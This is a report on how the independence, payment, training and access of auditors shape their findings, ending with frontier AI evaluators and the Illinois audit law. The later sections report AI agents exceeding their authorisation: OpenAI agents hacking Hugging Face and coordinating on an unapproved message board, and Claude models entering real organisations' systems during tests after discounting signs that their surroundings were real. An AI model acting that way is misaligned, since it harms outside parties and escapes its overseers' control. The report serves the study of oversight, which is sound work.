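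The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to submit yearly emissions audits, many of them done by private firms. The auditors were well qualified on paper. Each four-person team needed degrees in chemistry, biology, and chemical and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

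Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
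- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it when the colleges measured. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

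The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, mostly because the worst polluters had improved. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new one. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so better knowledge can't explain the results.

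The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory that still picks its auditor will prefer a lenient one, and an auditor who earns more but faces no repeat measurements can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. The accuracy bonus seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

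*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) came closer to isolating the effect of payment. It studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large company carried out between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought from the factories. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, underpaid wages and blocked exits, and found 6.5 violations on average. The study compares audits of the same factory and allows for improvement from one audit to the next.

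| Difference between audits | Effect on violations found |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course | 2% more |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No significant effect |
| Mixed team, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The team arrives unannounced | No significant effect |

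The payment effect is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more harm than letting it pay the auditor. Manufacturers usually do both when they hire a notified body, a technical service or an evaluation laboratory.

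Repeat measurements like Gujarat's would work better for some products than for others. A second team that analysed a few PIP implants would have found the wrong gel, but the Volkswagens would have passed a second run of the emissions cycle. A meaningful repeat for a security chip would require a new evaluation, which takes months rather than a day.

### Training and experience

Specific training helped the factory auditors more than general education did. Short and colleagues estimated that a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would find about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Similar training might have helped the PIP auditors.

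Experience also helped, but less with each year. In the study's model, the expected number of violations is proportional to

$$e^{\,0.07t - 0.004t^2}$$

where $t$ is the length of service, in years, of the team's longest-serving member. A team with a five-year veteran should find about 20% more than a team whose longest-serving member has one year. Going from five years to nine adds only about 6%, and after that the curve turns down.

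These auditors mostly answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a workshop had emergency lighting. The closest evidence on a technical field concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose investigators inspect drug plants. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft of an article that Macher, Mayo and Nickerson published in 2011, covers 14,162 inspections by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. It measures how often an inspection led the agency to recommend sanctions or other official action.

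An investigator who had done ten inspections in the previous year was 20 percentage points more likely to report a problem that serious than one who had done five. Inspections from the year before that didn't help. If the same holds for testing bodies, a reviewer who sees two files a year may lose skill between them, and NIST's requirement that laboratories keep submitting reports looks sensible.

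The results on training are harder to interpret. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were 26 points more likely to report a serious problem, but those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were 33 points less likely. The second course may have taught people to recognise harmless oddities, or made them too willing to accept a company's explanation. It is unclear which, because nobody checked whether the findings were correct. The FDA also didn't assign courses at random, and effects this large from a single course are somewhat suspicious.

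A manufacturer's result also depended partly on which investigator inspected the plant. The strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to report a serious problem, even after the researchers allowed for training, recent practice and the type of plant.

All these studies measure how often inspectors find known kinds of problem. Drug manufacturing rules date from 1962, and the FDA had decades to learn what a badly run plant looks like. Nobody has run a comparable study of whether training or experience helps people notice a new kind of flaw, such as the one that Infineon's evaluators missed for 14 years.

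### Rotation or familiarity

An inspector who returns to the same factory knows the site better but may look less carefully. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested this on medical device plants that the FDA inspected over seven years. They measured quality by later product recalls, which is better than counting violations because it doesn't depend on the inspector's own report.

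A poor result on an investigator's first visit to a plant reliably predicted recalls, but results from the same investigator's later visits did not. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reported that Ball saw a danger of complacency.

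The figure for third visits is uncertain because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits, according to the study's appendix. The FDA may also send the same investigator back to plants it is worried about, and those plants would have more recalls anyway. The 4% drop that Short and colleagues found for returning auditors is consistent with that figure and comes from a much larger sample, but it is small.

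The main evidence against rotation comes from financial auditing. American rules require the partner who leads a company's audit to step aside after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audits. Their sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 compulsory rotations from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner served, and little sign that audits benefited from a new partner's fresh look.

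No partner in the study could stay beyond five years, so the results don't show that familiarity is harmless over longer periods. They may show that accounting firms have learned to rotate partners well. Incoming partners often shadowed the outgoing ones, and audit hours rose after a change. The rest of the firm, with its files and knowledge of the client, stayed in place. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that changing the whole audit firm, or a partner ahead of schedule, was more disruptive.

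Rotation also has a drawback if the replacement knows less. Suppose a factory auditor with five years' service works alone and has visited a factory before. By Short and colleagues' estimates, someone new to the factory would find about 4% more violations, but a newcomer with less than about four years' service would lose that gain through lack of experience. Familiarity probably matters more in a technical field, since a new evaluator may need weeks to understand a chip's design.

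Manufacturers and FDA staff also told Macher and colleagues that companies avoided improving their production processes, because a different investigator might object to something the last one had accepted.

For complicated products, the sensible compromise is to rotate reviewers but have the old and new ones overlap, so that the testing body keeps the knowledge. A notified body that follows the EU's advice to have two reviewers per code could do this. A body with only one would have to either keep a reviewer who has reviewed the same product for too long or switch to one who doesn't know it.

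### Time and attention

The number of violations an inspector finds can also depend on the time of day. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020) covers thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day went on, and about 5% fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place with bad results. The researchers estimated that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of a previous bad result were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

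These percentages show that people with the same training find fewer problems when finding one means staying late. An evaluator with a fixed budget and a waiting client has a similar reason to stop looking, though the percentages are not a guide to the size of the effect in a three-month chip evaluation.

Inspectors also work harder when they expect someone to check them. Large accounting firms review some of their own audits. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that the firms' choice of audits to review was often predictable, and that teams put extra work into the audits they expected to be reviewed. Similarly, an accreditor that watches a laboratory's test on an agreed day may see more careful work than usual. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by choosing readings at random and arriving without warning.

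Surprise doesn't always help, though. Short and colleagues found no clear difference between announced and unannounced audits, perhaps because a factory can't add an emergency exit in a few weeks. Surprise matters more when the evidence is easy to move, as it was at PIP.

### Moving between regulators and industry

Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2018), in *The Revolving Door between the PCAOB and Large Audit Firms*, found that accounting firms with more inspection deficiencies hired more former PCAOB staff, and that firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies afterwards. They traced 104 former inspection staff to the 11 largest firms and compared the firms' records across 2,361 inspections, according to the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School.

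The new employees may have improved the audits, or they may have known what the inspectors would look at. A firm also tends to improve after an unusually bad year, regardless of whom it hires. The number of deficiencies found depends on the inspectors as well as the audits. It fell so sharply at the four largest firms between 2024 and 2025 that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) put the odds of the drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The article left open whether the audits had improved or the inspections had become more lenient.

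*Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex, 2024) tests whether audits improve when firms hire the regulator's former staff, on the theory that those staff gained useful expertise there. *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024), an article from Maex's university, George Mason, presents the results as a potential benefit but also mentions the KPMG case, in which former PCAOB staff tipped off the firm about planned inspections.

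These studies follow people who leave the regulator for the companies it inspects. Notified bodies mostly need to recruit from industry, and the studies don't measure whether reviewers who come from industry find more faults or go easier on their former colleagues. They also leave out what the regulator loses when its staff leave.

The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, down from 1,671 in 2019, and officials blamed a shortage of investigators, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*. The figures come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. It concluded that the continuing loss of experienced investigators was already affecting the FDA's ability to meet its inspection goals, and it listed travel, workload and work-life balance among the causes, RAPS reported. Higher salaries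 alone might not have kept those investigators, particularly once other jobs let them work from home.

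## Frontier AI evaluators: staff and access

A frontier AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Its staff might test whether a model can break into a computer network, do AI research without human help, or help someone build a biological weapon. They may also look for signs that a model deceives its users or works around its developer's controls.

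Frontier AI evaluators are short of staff, as the FDA's drug inspectors were, and they lack most of the structure around a notified body or a chip laboratory. They have no agreed technical standards to test against, and developers usually decide whether to give them access. In its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged the science too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

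### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists all three among the outside evaluators, along with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

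The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, which includes looking for hidden backdoors in AI systems from rival countries.

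New kinds of organisation are starting to evaluate frontier AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and to be independent, without shares in the developer or financial dependence on it. Accenture may find it harder than METR to show its independence, because Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

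### Staff, money and pay

METR was looking for about $5 million for each of its three areas of work in 2026 (assessing risk, measuring capabilities and studying how well automated systems can monitor AI), which would total about $15 million, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The British government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million in 2023. METR relies on donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations, which removes the incentive that distorted the factory audits in Gujarat. Developers can still influence its work by deciding how much it may see.

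The teams are small. METR sent two employees to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and six to Anthropic in the autumn. Some people work on several projects at once. Beth Barnes and Nikola Jurkovic, for instance, wrote an October review of Anthropic's risk report with a third person, and both contributed to METR's main measurement study in November. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity forces it to measure some new models late and skip others.

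Evaluators compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. In 2025 UK AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year (roughly $190,000), while OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 before shares. Anthropic's recent stock market listing has probably widened the gap. It also makes recruiting from Anthropic harder, because an engineer who left to evaluate the company would have to give up shares in it.

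Some people move from AI developers to evaluators. Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI. Such moves bring in knowledge that evaluators couldn't easily get elsewhere, but they also mean that evaluators often know the people whose work they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

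Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

The argument about authority is the strongest of these, because METR would have no right to stay if Anthropic withdrew its invitation, even with more staff or stricter rules on friendships. Social ties matter too, but excluding everyone with friends at a developer would leave very few people who understand the models.

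### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes including the reasoning it writes first. This reasoning helps them tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or declined to try. They may also get a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, which could hide a dangerous ability.

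Grey-box access also gives evaluators some of the model's internal values, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, and would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the small probability directly.

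With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything inside the model, including its activations (the values the network computes as it processes a prompt), and can train it further. This lets them test whether a little extra training brings out an ability that the released model seems to lack.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They offer these levels as one way to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

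| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The information a developer gives evaluators might cover its training data, its own test results and details of its safeguards. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer has already run can look for what those tests left out.

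The time evaluators get with a model before release can range from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI had earlier planned one to two weeks for its lightest, mostly automated set of tests, including quality checks and the report. Its deepest evaluations, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, could take several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week is mostly limited to tests it already has, so it may miss a new capability that nobody has written a test for.

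### What evaluators have been given

METR had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. In 2026 METR's work moved beyond testing models toward investigating developers, so access to documents and the right to publish became more important.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators had | What the developer could do to the text |
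|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, August | Six days on OpenAI's premises for a team of three | Redact it; the team noted the places where this removed something important |
| Review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact any non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

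OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking into Hugging Face and coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had approved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then investigated independently at OpenAI to try to work out what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

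OpenAI limited the period the team could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give a longer one starting on 26 June. Either way, only OpenAI's own report covered the days after the attack. An outside team would have wanted to examine those days too, because OpenAI hadn't known that its agents were hacking anyone.

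According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. That is a fair goal, but the board gets its powers from a law, and no developer's invitation can match them.

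The two reviews at Anthropic show how much difference the documents make. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They had only the company's written argument, so they could judge whether it made sense but couldn't check the facts behind it.

For the November assessment, METR could compare Anthropic's claims with the company's data. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report included a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative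 than "less than two". Testing the released models could not have revealed this difference between the public and private wording.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence against Gyges, since METR published this inconvenient finding while its staff were working inside the company.

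Readers can't check much of the reasoning, though, because some of the evidence is redacted. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also admits that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which is when outsiders would most want to see it for themselves.

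The terms announced on 15 October look narrower than that. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and may require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But in the November assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so either that assessment was done under different terms or the categories are broader in practice than they sound.

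Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to developers. She also thinks developers' claims about risk are too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Competing developers would also learn from the published evidence, since they rarely share details of their safety work privately. Some details are still redacted because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same.

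### The security case against wide access

A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers set in training, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Smaller leaks matter too, and Charnock and colleagues cite research that used only log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

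Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May someone systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets needs security about as strong as theirs but has a far smaller budget.

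Hurel and colleagues tried to make this discussion more precise. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of evaluators and developers. They sorted the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists

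Their access and risk matrix sets these categories against six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and rates the severity of each access-related risk. This makes it possible to choose protections for the access an evaluation needs, without treating every evaluator as a potential thief of the whole model. METR's stolen key, for example, falls under stolen credentials, and sensible protections would include limiting what each key can do and making it expire when the evaluation ends.

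The paper assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both, which is useful because a small evaluator may otherwise assume that the developer has handled it. The ratings are based on expert opinion, not on a record of actual breaches, and Hurel and colleagues describe the matrix as incomplete. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

Working on the developer's premises avoids many of these risks because the secrets stay on site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team uses company equipment and workspace. Chip laboratories handle the most secret designs in a similar way. A developer can also disclose in stages, letting on-site evaluators see almost everything while the public gets their conclusions and a description of what was left out. However, evaluators who work in a company's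 offices for months may begin to adopt its views.

Other protections are technical. A developer can let evaluators examine some of a model's internal values through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could allow deeper tests, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to be more efficient and easier to run.

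These safeguards take up the developer's staff time, and long evaluations can delay a release. Appointing one person to deal with the evaluators would help, and standard contract terms would shorten negotiations.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, sees outside assessment as an addition to a company's own safety work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways outsiders can help. They can confirm the developer's results, for instance by repeating a test or reviewing its design. They can also test the same claims with their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of classified subjects.

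Repeating a test is hard because the evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The Forum suggests focusing on tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, provided that the evaluator chooses which tests to repeat.

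The Forum also says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Both statements were true in 2025 and probably still are. But developers caused part of the shortage, because evaluators can't learn to examine a model's internal values or a company's private data without access to them.

The Forum's members would still decide when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply they can test. They have a good argument for controlling the timing, because only the developer knows when a new model is ready to test. That doesn't justify controlling the depth, because an evaluator that has spent a few days with a model and seen something worrying can judge better than the developer whether three more weeks of testing are needed.

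### Models that outgrow their tests

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the time horizon. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$.

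The measure works poorly once models can do nearly every task in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours. A model with a horizon of 27 hours should complete 77% of those tasks, and a model with twice that horizon 87%. If the set has ten such tasks, the difference is about one task, which could easily be luck.

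In a March 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could create new software tasks fast enough to measure models through the end of the year. The researcher no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by then.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. They found horizons (the length of tasks a model can do) of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow from one hour to eight in less than 11 months, and about a hundredfold in the two years that may separate an accreditor's visits.

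Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare because people have to do them first. If METR added 20 tasks that take 24 hours each and had three people attempt every one, it would need 1,440 hours of skilled work, or about nine months for one person working full time, before anyone tested a model.

METR also added open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, evaluators can't leave the design of new tests to the models they are testing, though this may change because models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

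*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models to check how meaningful the time horizon is. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

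In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's data on how long tasks take people. METR had treated the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, even for tasks that few people had attempted. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

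METR's measurements are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do. A developer that has promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability needs evidence of what that model can do. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

### Tests that reached the outside world

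An evaluator tests whether a model can break into computers by asking it to find a piece of text hidden in a practice network. The model runs without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the evaluator has to seal the network off from the internet.

In 2026, Anthropic found four occasions on which a test environment wasn't sealed. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models exploited common vulnerabilities such as weak passwords, and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

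Irregular, an outside tester, was Anthropic's partner for the evaluations, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access on. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic took full responsibility and suspended cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet.

Anthropic found the fourth case in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that its first search had missed. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The same partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting signs that their surroundings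 were real, though they didn't try to hide what they were doing.

UK AISI, a government tester, reported a separate incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. METR's first scan of its evaluations found no evidence that an agent had hacked any outside party, and METR promised a fuller account.

Irregular and UK AISI are among the most experienced organisations in this field, so a lack of hacking expertise is unlikely to be the cause. Keeping a test contained is a separate skill, closer to the work of a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Other testing bodies have had little reason to develop it, since the products they test, such as smart cards, don't attack other companies during an evaluation.

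A tester who tried to open an outside website from inside the practice network would have discovered the open connection within seconds. Trial runs would not have been a reliable check, because the models caused only three known incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts. The harder task is to make one named person, at the developer or the evaluator, responsible for checking the connection before every test and after every change to the set-up.

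## Rules for qualifying AI testers and auditors

Governments and private bodies have begun to write rules on who is competent to check AI. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier model developers from 2028, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the frontier developers that sign it to use outside evaluators. A frontier AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, so it covers more than a test of one model.

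Other schemes deal mainly with ordinary business uses of AI. Singapore accredits firms that test applications such as chatbots, and CREST, an international cybersecurity body, accredits firms that look for security holes in AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard, applies to organisations that certify how a company manages its AI.

| | Illinois law | EU Code of Practice | Singapore's programme | ISO/IEC 42006 |
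|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges competence? | The developer | The developer | A foundation linked to the government | An accreditation body |
| What must staff know? | The safety of frontier models | The risk in question and how to evaluate models | The particular tests the firm sells | AI in general, the client's technology, and auditing |
| What access is guaranteed? | All materials reasonably necessary | "Adequate" access to the model, plus information and time | None; the client decides | Set by the contract with the client |
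| Who pays? | The developer | Not specified | The client pays for tests; accreditation is free | The client |
| Who rechecks competence? | Nobody | Nobody | The foundation, every 12 months | The accreditation body, at least every two years |

### What Illinois requires of an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

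From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish and follow a framework if they have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework describes how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects its model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

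The developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one. But the audit also covers a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this, the auditor must determine whether the company's public claims are true, which takes much more expertise than comparing its conduct with its own procedures.

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this, or require those experts to work on the audit. An accounting firm that once hired two AI safety researchers as contractors might formally qualify, even if neither worked on the audit. The audit report must list everyone who took part, so an outsider could at least notice that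 the researchers were missing.

The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where it refers to an established body of rules. Frontier AI auditing has no equivalent yet.

Nobody accredits the auditors. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the audit reports, but the Act doesn't let either of them approve or license auditors. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit done, and could presumably argue that an audit by unqualified people doesn't count. The developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

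The Act is stronger on access. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes, much as chip makers do with their most secret designs. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants them would have to argue that they count as necessary materials or negotiate for them in the contract.

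State officials, however, see only a redacted report. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. The Act lets the Attorney General and the agency ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". No clause requires a developer to hand over an unredacted report, but one exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters must have thought that officials might obtain one somehow, perhaps in a lawsuit.

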